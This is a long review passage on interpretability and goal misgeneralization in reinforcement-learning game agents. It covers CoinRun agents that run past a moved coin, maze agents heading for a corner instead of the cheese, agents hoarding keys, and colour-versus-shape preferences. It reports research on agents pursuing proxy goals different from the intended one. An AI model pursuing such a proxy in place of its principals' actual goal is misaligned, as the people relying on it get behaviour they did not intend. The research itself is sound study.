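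The team tried many ways to fix this, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They shifted the image randomly by larger or smaller amounts between steps, which normally favours patterns that don't depend on exact pixels. They penalized extreme colours, optimized for NMF directions instead of single channels, and tried to match the overall activations of a real image. They also changed the training. They gave the game randomly generated sprites (the small pictures that represent objects), added noise to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs designed to fool it.

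The team's explanation is that CoinRun requires very little vision. The game contains only a handful of sprites, so a network can recognize a coin by a few pixels in the right colours. This works on every image the game can produce. But feature visualization searches among all possible images, nearly all of which look nothing like CoinRun, and a network that relies on a few pixels can respond strongly to meaningless noise. For the same reason, the team based its labels on patches from real games.

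Filan (2024) found much the same in his Berkeley dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, with networks that predict CoinRun's reward rather than play the game. These networks receive the images before and after an action and predict 10 if the agent has just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. They were accurate on ordinary test data, but when Filan optimized the images for a high prediction, one network predicted a reward of 724 for an arrangement of blotches. When he started from a real image of an agent reaching the coin, 128 optimization steps raised the prediction to 1,401 and turned almost the whole screen into random-looking pixels.

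In other tests, the networks predicted high rewards for images of random noise, and he could edit real images to show the agent reaching the coin while the networks predicted no reward. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity off the activations, could not accurately recover the distance between the agent and the coin. A network would presumably need that distance if it had properly learned that touching the coin brings reward. Since the camera follows the player and the coin is always at the end of the level, most rewarded images look alike, and the networks may have learned a pattern of pixels at the centre of the screen. Adversarial training helped somewhat, and by the end of it the optimized images had yellow pixels where the coin had been and a bluish-white smudge resembling the player.

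### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team found object features in only one layer, and noticed that the arrangement of objects is also what CoinRun randomizes. The generator shuffles the positions of saws, boxes and platforms but always uses the same few pictures and rules. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour patterns, and the later ones contained mixtures of objects that nobody could interpret.

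This led the researchers to propose the *diversity hypothesis*: at a given level of abstraction, interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. The argument for "only if" is that when an agent can do well by memorizing, training does not push it towards general features such as "saw", and people can only make sense of general features. The "if" part is weaker because a feature must also be useful for the task, so the researchers expect it to hold often but not always.

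To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then examined eight features in every agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. A feature that responded to background scenery counted against the agent. The table shows results averaged over both agents and, for the features, over both raters.

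| Training levels | Unseen levels solved (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.8–52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.3–22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10.0–21.3 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.8–45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.8–90.0 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75.0–90.0 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70.0–96.3 |

All the agents solved more than 99% of their own training levels, so the differences between them don't come from a failure to learn those levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each episode, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. Its features focused on background objects. Raileanu and Fergus described the same shortcut in their Ninja example.

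The overall trend is clear, but generalization and interpretability are less closely linked than the hypothesis might suggest. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the share of unseen levels that the agents solved rose by 11 percentage points, while their features became no easier to interpret. Most of the improvement in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. The ratings are also noisy. For the same 100-level agent, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable.

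The team points out two more flaws. The raters could partly guess the number of levels, because a smoothly rising value reveals that an agent has memorized its levels. They also found the work tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which makes it more likely that they stopped at a point that favoured it. The team calls the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

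The team's feature visualization still failed after randomly generated sprites made the images more diverse, which complicates the hypothesis further. The team took this as a sign that diversity has to be judged against what the task requires. An agent that can get by with a few pixels does not need to learn more about a coin's appearance, however many kinds of coin it meets. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, since a researcher who finds no interpretable features can always say that the diversity was of the wrong kind. The team also left open whether the hard-to-read features disappear when training becomes diverse or survive alongside the readable ones. If they survive, a method that finds only readable features will miss part of what drives the agent.

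### Agents with memory

Hilton's team avoided agents with memory because it would have had to visualize several images at once. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent with a recurrent network, which passes a *hidden state* from each step to the next. Lee Sharkey presented this work in a talk, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. An unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, describes the same approach in more detail.

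Memory makes it harder to trace what caused an action. An agent's earlier moves affect its present ones both through the hidden state and through the game, since a jump changes what the agent sees next. We can compute gradients through the hidden state because the network is differentiable, but not through the game, because it is ordinary program code.

The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the game. It takes a list of numbers (the latent vector) and generates a sequence of play in which the real agent, its weights frozen, chooses the actions. Gradients can pass through both the agent and the imitation game, so the researchers could adjust the latent vector to generate sequences in which the value was very high, the value fell sharply, or the agent made a particular series of moves. This method restricts the search to plausible images, so the results are short videos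 that look like CoinRun instead of the earlier clouds of colour.

Maximizing a single number in the hidden state gave films that were hard to interpret, while maximizing combinations of numbers that tended to vary together gave more meaningful ones. To check their interpretations, the researchers changed the hidden state as the agent played. Whenever the hidden state moved in the direction they had linked to saws, they moved it in the direction for boxes instead. Boxes are safe to land on, and the altered agent jumped onto saws much more often. A similar swap made it jump into chasms as if they had islands to land on. *Saliency as causality* gives no figures for either effect, so neither can be compared with the 39% from the earlier edit.

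The method's main weakness is its simulator. The team had to replace CoinRun's backgrounds with plain black, and simulated play sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. A simulator of that size also seemed unable to model CaveFlyer, a game with richer physics. The simulated agent always took its most probable action, so the method leaves out anything an agent does only occasionally.

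### Grouping moments of play

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied whole situations rather than objects. They asked whether situations with similar meanings are close together in a network's internal features, even when the images differ. Earlier work had looked for this in Atari games, where scenes repeat and a cluster might just contain images that look alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore used CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper and FruitBot.

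They added a small module to a standard PPO agent with an IMPALA network. One part maps the network's features to points on a plane, trying to keep similar moments together. It measures the similarity of two moments i and j by

d(i, j) = (1 + ‖f(i) − f(j)‖² / 20)^(−21/2)

where f gives the features, and divides by the sum over all pairs to get a share p. It does the same with the points on the plane to get a share q, and training minimizes −Σ p·log q, which pulls the two sets of shares together. The other part of the module places eight markers on the plane and assigns every moment to the nearest one. The policy receives the number of that marker as an extra input. Scores stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

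In Ninja, the eight groups correspond to recognizable behaviours, such as walking along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. Fifteen people each watched clips, sorted by group, from two of the games Jumper, FruitBot and Ninja. They rated whether the clips in a group consistently showed the same skill, whether the clips matched the group's description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.10 and 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 5.

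These results don't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning produces such groups by itself. Their module trains together with the agent, and they acknowledge that it makes the clusters in the agent's own features denser. When they used t-SNE, a common method for drawing such maps, to plot the features of an ordinary PPO agent, no clear clusters appeared.

The most interesting finding in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (NeurIPS 2025) concerns the end of a Ninja level. One group contains moments when the agent goes to the right edge and touches the mushroom. Moments entered this group when the wall on the right came into view, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one episode, the agent reached a wall with no mushroom beside it and walked back and forth on the ledge for a long time without leaving the group.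 The network had apparently tied finishing the level to the wall. CoinRun's coin and wall create the same ambiguity. This is only one episode, but the game was unmodified.

### Newer work and the missing test

A proper test of the diversity hypothesis would require training otherwise identical agents on different numbers of levels and having raters, or an automatic measure, judge their features blind. None of the following studies from 2025 and 2026 does this.

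*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) is the closest in subject. Pandev trained five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels for 1 million steps each and made heat maps showing which parts of the screen influenced them. An agent given a curiosity bonus for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict gradually came to focus on platform edges and collectible items. If ten levels are enough to produce that focus, the result counts against the hypothesis. But Pandev judged the maps by eye and chose to compare the two agents with the clearest contrast. His measurements of "representation quality" come from a separate network that he trained on the images each agent had collected, so they reflect where the agents went more than how the agents' own networks represent what they saw.

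*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) tries to use an agent's weights to predict how well it will generalize, without interpreting any features. Each of its CoinRun agents trained on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and then played 500 unseen levels. Hilton's team left open whether unreadable features are a sign that an agent will fail on new levels. A predictor based on weights could help answer that question, but only if someone also rated how readable the same agents' features are.

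Researchers have also begun to apply sparse autoencoders to game-playing agents. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and it can separate concepts that share the same channels. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares such features with human concepts in a game of sorting shapes into buckets. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) studied agents that play *Ms. Pac-Man* and found fewer interpretable features than he had expected from work on language models. His best agents consistently yielded about 400 to 550 features, and he suggests that the game may not need more. Another possible reason, based on the diversity hypothesis, is that *Ms. Pac-Man* has few mazes. Researchers could tell the two explanations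 apart by varying the number of levels in Procgen.

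## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

The Ninja agent's pacing in front of a bare wall arose by chance in one episode of an unmodified game. In 2021 five researchers deliberately produced the same kind of mistake. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and tested it on levels with the coin moved elsewhere. The agent still cleared saws and chasms, but it often ran past the coin and finished at the far end.

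In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues presented this as the first experimental demonstration of a failure that others had only described. Jan Leike and colleagues had described a "reward-result gap" between the reward used in training and the one a system appears to pursue, and Evan Hubinger had introduced the term "objective robustness" in 2020. A revised version of the paper, with new tests and a formal definition, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. It replaced Hubinger's term with "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues credit to Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

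### Moving the coin

The agent used the usual IMPALA network without memory and trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels at the hard setting. A run took about 30 hours on a GPU. In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot the player could reach.

On these levels the agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed and carried on to the end of the level. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this with changing the contrast of the images a CoinRun agent receives, which produces a capability failure. The score drops in both cases, but only the agent with the moved coin still plays well.

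Agents often pick up the coin by accident, so the number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a fix based on further learning in unlabelled levels, repeated the original training. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent, included to show how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. Apparently, the standard agent collected nearly all its coins because they were on the route it was already taking.

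Koch and colleagues argue that this kind of failure deserves separate attention because incompetence limits the harm an agent can do, while an agent with a mistaken goal uses all its skills to pursue it. CoinRun can't show this difference in harm because the score never falls below zero. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment that does. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, collected one penalty after another, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

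### How often the coin has to move

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training too. Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of cases, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted capability failures, in which the agent reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, separately from goal failures, in which it missed the coin but reached the end.

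Goal failures became rarer as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose, and most of the improvement came at the first step, from 0% to 2%. The papers plot these rates but don't give the numbers. adamShimi, commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the forum post that accompanied the preprint, read the chart as showing a threefold drop at 2%. A possible reason is that the agent loses nothing by going for the coin in ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. The rare levels where it is elsewhere would then all train the policy toward the coin, and the ordinary levels would not counteract this.

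adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the coin moved more often. He suggested that a few random coins may teach a network that running right is not enough before it has become competent at anything more complicated. He offered this as a guess, and wondered how to check it.

Even the agent that never saw a displaced coin in training may have responded to the coin somewhat. Langosco and colleagues used a baseline with an invisible coin to measure how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Such an agent should do equally well whether or not the coin is visible. If a hypothetical agent missed the coin in 40% of levels when it was invisible and 35% when it was visible, seeing the coin must have changed its route in some levels. The actual agent missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so the coin did influence it, though too little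 to make "get the coin" a good description of its behavior.

### DeepMind's replication

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using the training algorithm V-MPO instead of PPO, a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels. They trained ten agents for each condition, kept the best-scoring version of each, and tested it over 1,000 episodes. With the coin in the middle of the level, these agents also typically ignored it, ran to the end and scored poorly. The mistake therefore doesn't depend on PPO, a lack of memory, or a shortage of levels.

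They also tried drawing the coin's horizontal position at random from a stretch at the right-hand end of every level, rather than moving the coin in a small share of levels, and varied the length of that stretch. A stretch covering the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in the test levels, including the left 80%, where no coin had appeared in training.

The training levels don't have to cover every position that the coin may take later. Once the end of the level no longer marks the coin's exact position, the coin's appearance becomes the more reliable cue, and it looks the same anywhere in the level. Shah and colleagues warn that this remedy depends on knowing in advance which feature to vary, which the CoinRun experimenters knew because they had set up the misleading cue themselves.

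In the replication, Shah and colleagues' standard agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not it could see the coin, and they conclude that it hit coins purely by chance. In the original study, Langosco and colleagues had found that the agent was slightly drawn to the coin. The two teams trained different networks with different algorithms, and one reported the average reward while the other reported the rate of missed coins. Either the training or the measure could explain the discrepancy. In both studies, the coin had little influence on where the agent went.

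### What the critic responds to

The critic does not affect the agent's moves after training, so an agent that runs past the coin could still have a critic that assigns the coin a high value. Hilton's team at OpenAI had found a critic that attributed positive value to the coin in ordinary levels.

In their forum post, Koch (writing as jbkjr) and Langosco applied that team's tools to levels with displaced coins. They first confirmed that OpenAI's published network made the same mistake as their own. The attribution method generally gave the displaced coin no positive value. When they looked for a coin feature by factorizing the activations, as Hilton's team had done, they found coins scattered over several features, often mixed with saws or coloured ground. They called this part somewhat inconclusive. They also tracked the critic's estimate throughout one episode, and it rose far more when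 the wall at the end came into view than at the coin.

Hilton replied in the comments that these tests had mixed the two versions of CoinRun. The network was trained on the original game, as his team's 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* makes clear, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version. The network therefore faced two changes at once, a displaced coin and a missing speed display. The missing display matters for the coin feature in particular, because that feature also responded to the display.

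He raised two further problems. jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose which features to look at and to measure each feature's effect on the value, so they might have missed a coin feature with a weaker effect. And if the coin did affect the value less, the tests couldn't show whether the early layers had detected it less strongly or the later layers had given it less weight. Hilton suggested running the comparison again with the matching version, for which his team had also published a network. These problems didn't affect the main result, and he had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

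The 2022 paper has more direct tests. Across 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found no discernible effect of the coin on the critic's estimate. They also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall had a large influence in both ordinary and altered levels, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. Like Hilton's team, they found the sign of an influence hard to interpret, so they looked only at its size. They concluded from the maps that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but did not rule out that the coin mattered.

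To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, which its critic valued most, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases, the agent went straight through it. The critic had apparently learned to value being near the wall, while the actor had learned to go right.

The difference makes sense because the actor and the critic are trained for different tasks. In an ordinary level, going right is correct almost everywhere, so the actor can do well without information about how far away the end is. The critic has to predict discounted reward, which depends on how many steps remain, and a wall coming into view is a strong sign that the end is near. Both learn from the same episodes and share their early layers, but no training level contains a passable wall, so their disagreement never appears during training. If training had continued in levels with passable walls, a critic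 that assigned a higher value to the wall than to the space beyond it would have marked the steps past the wall as worse than expected, and PPO would have made those steps less likely.

The permeable wall is an imperfect test of the actor's goal because training episodes end as soon as the player takes the coin, so an agent heading for the wall would never have had to learn to stop there. Still, "go right" predicts what the agent did in all 114 cases, while "go to the wall" needs an extra assumption to explain why it didn't stop.

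### Agents and devices

Calling the behaviour goal misgeneralization requires a way to distinguish a goal from a pattern of movement. Koch and colleagues used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal is useful for predicting its behaviour. This excludes the trivial "goal" of doing whatever the policy already does, because attributing that goal to the system doesn't help predict anything new.

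The 2022 version turns the idea into a calculation, using a method that Laurent Orseau, who joined the project as a co-author, had published with colleagues in 2018. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and moves in one episode. Two rival models each give a probability to τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R)·p(τ | R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d)·p(τ | d), summed over possible devices d

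A *device* is a mechanism that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule, with no goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is before the agent is observed. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the test environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent model than under the device model.

Langosco and colleagues illustrated this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals are every accessible square and the square containing the true goal, all weighted equally. The model agent heads for its goal but makes a random move with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. A device responds only to whether the next square in the direction of its last move is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. It follows a fixed rule for each case, again with some random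 moves.

The researchers scripted four kinds of trajectory:

- In the ordinary case, the player starts at a random square and takes the shortest path to the goal, which is where it always was.
- For goal misgeneralization, the goal has moved, but the player still takes the shortest path to the old square.
- For a capability failure, the goal stays put, but the player knows only one route to it. It wanders at random for 50 steps unless it happens to cross that route, which it then follows.
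- A robust player takes the shortest path to the goal even after it has moved.

The capability failure shows how the arithmetic works. The paper gives the probabilities as negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable trajectory. The figure is 72 under the agent model and 69 under the device model. If both models are equally plausible at the outset, the probability that the player is an agent is

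e⁻⁷² / (e⁻⁷² + e⁻⁶⁹) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

The published value is 0.0674. Rounding could explain the gap, since unrounded figures of 71.8 and 69.2 would give about 0.07. Either way, the player is much more likely to be a device.

The 69 is close to what pure chance would give. A 50-step walk with four equally likely directions has a probability of (1/4)⁵⁰, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. The agent model does slightly worse because it assigns some probability to purposeful routes, which the wandering player didn't take. In the second kind of trajectory, the player heads for one square from many different starting points. The goal "go to that square" describes this easily, but a rule based only on the next square can't.

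In the grid, the definition sorts clear cases as intended, but the researchers had scripted those cases to imitate the behaviours in question. In CoinRun, they judged the agent by watching it. Applying the calculation there would require weighted lists of everything the agent might be pursuing and every mechanism that might drive it instead, and the result could depend on the choice of lists and weights. Koch and colleagues expected that a classification closer to practice or better grounded in theory might one day replace the distinction between goal failures and capability failures.

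Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Without this requirement, an agent that ran past a coin on a ledge too high for it to reach would count as having the wrong goal, even though it might only lack the jumping skill. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little further training or prompting would get it to do the task well. The CoinRun agent very probably meets this requirement, since it can already jump and dodge, and the altered levels demand the same skills.

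### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterward.

An agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail anywhere else. In an altered level, it would often die or get stuck on the way, which is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. Training on more levels, the usual remedy for overfitting, makes the agent better at getting through any level. But if the coin never moves during training, it also makes the agent better at reaching the coin's usual location when the coin is somewhere else.

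Both conditions are easy to meet, because most real tasks require varied training and complex environments contain many things that tend to accompany success. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends largely on the *inductive biases* of its network and training algorithm, meaning the solutions they tend to produce when several fit the data equally well. Koch and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hubinger and others, expect agents to learn a proxy more often when it is simpler than the intended goal, easier to predict, or more frequently rewarded. They suspect simplicity is the reason in CoinRun, where the agent can move right by pressing mostly the same buttons but has to find the coin on the screen before it can pursue it. Their other experiments, in modified versions of Maze and Heist, involve different kinds of proxy.

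Koch and colleagues illustrate the general point with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly want things that used to go along with this, such as friendship and rich food. Where food is plentiful, a taste for calories leads to obesity. The analogy makes the mechanism easier to picture, but it is not evidence about neural networks. They say explicitly that their experiments prove only that such failures exist, not that they will occur in systems people care about.

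### Is the goal wrong, and is it a goal?

Nothing in ordinary CoinRun distinguishes pursuing the coin from pursuing the right-hand end, so one could object that the agent made no mistake, since its policy earns full reward on every level it was shown. On this view, the agent's behaviour is wrong only by the designer's standard, and the agent had no way of finding out that the coin was the intended goal.

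Koch and colleagues accept the premise and compare the agent's position to a known problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program tries to infer what reward someone is pursuing by watching them act. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, and watching longer in the same environment doesn't help. The CoinRun agent likewise has to infer its task from its rewards, and many tasks fit them. Koch and colleagues see this ambiguity as the difficulty itself, not as an excuse for the agent. Shah and colleagues similarly describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, not incorrect.

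The objection is right about who is to blame, but it doesn't cover all the evidence. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the reward did distinguish between the two goals, yet some runs still ended at the wall without the coin. Shah and colleagues have a clearer example in a small grid game. Agents earn points for apples and lose points to monsters, while shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after all the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples as a result. Their training had contained enough information to tell that apples earned points and shields didn't. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

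A second objection is that the CoinRun agent may not have a "goal" at all, only a reflex such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way". By the standard of agents and devices, an agent following such a reflex would be a device. Even the blank-screen agent in the Procgen paper often reached the coin in ordinary levels, so quite simple rules can often succeed in this game. The trained agent is much more skilful, but its skill lies in surviving, and a good set of reflexes for dodging saws doesn't amount to a goal.

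Both teams would reply that they claimed only to describe behaviour. Koch and colleagues don't assume that the agent represents its objective anywhere in the network, and Shah and colleagues' definition requires neither an internal representation nor a "desire". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later formalization of the problem, is similarly cautious and describes policies as behaving "as if" they were pursuing the proxy. Such a description is enough to predict that an agent will run past the next coin. It is less useful when "go right", "reach the end" and "stand by the wall" lead to different moves, as the permeable wall demonstrated.

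Goal language would be more informative if it predicted an agent's choices among many things it had never had to choose between. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent had trained with PPO to reach an object of one colour and shape, and most had then trained on a second object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They then gave every object a single score per agent, such that

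P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Training hadn't required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way, so the result supports talking about what an agent prefers. It doesn't show how the network works inside, because a network that merely responded more strongly to some shapes than to others would also produce consistent scores.

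Brown and Young also found that an agent's preferences depended on which features stood out and on the order of its training. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when the second object didn't share the preferred feature. So knowing the last reward an agent trained on is not enough to predict what it will pursue in a new maze.

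## Position, keys, colour and shape as mistaken goals

In CoinRun, the agent's proxy goal was to move in one direction. In Koch and colleagues' altered versions of Maze and Heist, agents pursued a place in the maze, keys that only help to earn the reward, or objects of the right colour but the wrong shape.

### Cheese in the corner

Evan Hubinger suggested the first maze experiment. The researchers changed Maze so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, trained an agent on those mazes, and tested it on ordinary mazes with the cheese at a random spot. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

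Koch and colleagues group this failure with CoinRun's because in both games the agent followed a simple rule of action instead of looking for a visible object. That explanation fits the maze less well. Only one route joins any two squares, so the route to the corner may start by going left or down, and the agent has to work it out from the walls. Reaching the cheese takes the same skill, except that the agent must also locate the cheese on the screen.

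For the 2022 version of the paper, the team trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random inside a block of squares in the corner. The block ranged from a single square to about 15 or 16 squares on a side. The agents kept using location even when it predicted the cheese's position only imperfectly.

DeepMind's CoinRun agents had done better, collecting coins anywhere once the coin's position varied over the last 20% of the level. This may be because the coin is off screen for much of a CoinRun episode, so "go right, and take the coin when it appears" works in both kinds of level. In the maze task, the whole maze is visible from the first step, so the cheese and the corner can require different routes immediately. And if the cheese is somewhere in a 5×5 block of a 25×25 maze, heading for the corner is correct for most of the way. The two experiments also used different networks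 and training algorithms, so this explanation is only a guess.

Interpretability researchers later studied a network from this series to learn how an agent represents its goal. Other researchers used corner mazes to test training methods that choose levels by regret.

### Too many keys

Matthew Barnett proposed the game Keys and Chests in 2019, and Koch and colleagues built it by adapting Heist. The player walks through a maze containing keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there are twice as many keys as chests.

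If a training level has three keys and six chests, the player can open at most three chests. It loses a reward for every key it misses, but it can skip three chests without losing any. In a level with six keys and three chests, three keys are enough to open every chest, so collecting the other three earns no reward and wastes time.

The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including ones it didn't need, before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. The agent seems to have responded to the sight of a key anywhere on the screen, since caution might explain collecting spare keys but not pursuing keys it already had. Chests were plentiful in training, so it presumably seldom had many unused keys on display.

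Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Much of the same behaviour would also fit a goal of collecting every key and then opening the chests. That would be a milder error because it would only delay the agent's rewards, and with the usual discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the value of a chest by about 5%. But the agent's average return was much lower in the test than in training. If the test levels had as many openable chests as the training levels, the agent must have left some of them shut as well as opening others late.

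An agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing in training, so this one did learn to open chests, but it misjudged how much a key is worth once keys are plentiful. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent could get full reward in training just by running right and surviving.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In the second maze experiment, which removes location as a cue, agents usually chose objects by colour rather than shape. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem at a random spot, then gave it mazes with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

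During training, the agent never saw yellow objects of another shape or lines of another colour, so whether its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether the designer wanted it to collect lines or yellow objects.

The 89% figure has a more practical weakness. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the image the agent receives, which the game shrinks from 512×512 pixels to 64×64. In a 25×25 maze, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. Across 100 random levels, the line vanished from the small image about half the time, and the gem 20% of the time. When both objects remained visible, each consisted of one to four coloured pixels. The red line also had a few yellow pixels on it, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line.

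An agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would reach the gem in about 50% + (50% − 20%)/2 = 65% of levels. The reported 89% is well above that, so visibility alone doesn't explain the result, but the evidence for a preference is weaker than it appears from the raw number. An object of one to four pixels also has little shape for an agent to prefer.

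### A thousand small agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a cleaner version of the experiment. Their mazes are all 5×5 and have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, and reaching either object ends the episode. A training run took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. In most conditions they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

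They measured skill by the average length of an episode. A trained agent takes about four steps to reach an object, and a random one takes about 96. They measured preference by the share of mazes in which the agent reaches a given object first. An agent heading straight for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

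The first agent the researchers trained behaved like the original one, and so did most of the first 100. They had learned to reach a yellow line, and they chose the yellow gem over the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line, though others still chose the gem. If the agents simply valued colour over shape, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

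Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way the image is coded. A picture reaches the network as three grids of brightness, one each for red, green and blue. (These colour channels are part of the input, unlike the channels that the network computes in its layers.) Yellow is red and green together with no blue. Against a black background, the objects look like this in each grid:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
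|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by looking at the red grid, the green grid or both, and the reward is the same in each case. An agent that has learned to use only the green grid can't see a red line, so when it is given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects, and the line looks exactly as it did in training. An agent that uses only the red grid can see the red line but not the green one. On this account, many agents that seem to prefer colour can't see the other object, and shape may decide where they go when they can see both.

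Red lines and green lines did not do equally well in the original experiment, perhaps because Maze's background pictures have an uneven mix of colours, which may make one grid more useful than another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if some had learned to use both grids.

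If the account is right, an agent that prefers green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This mostly held across the 100 agents, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), and the researchers had expected a closer fit. One agent, named Agent-8894 after its seed, chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape after all.

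Another test contradicted the account more directly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line with a black background, which leaves only the red grid to learn from. In that grid, a yellow line looks the same as the training object and a red gem does not, so the account predicts that every agent would choose the yellow line over the gem. About half went for the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this, but another result from the same agents may help. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, they reached the red line more than 80% of the time, as if they were avoiding the other. The researchers suggest that the agents treated green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might have led some of them to avoid it too.

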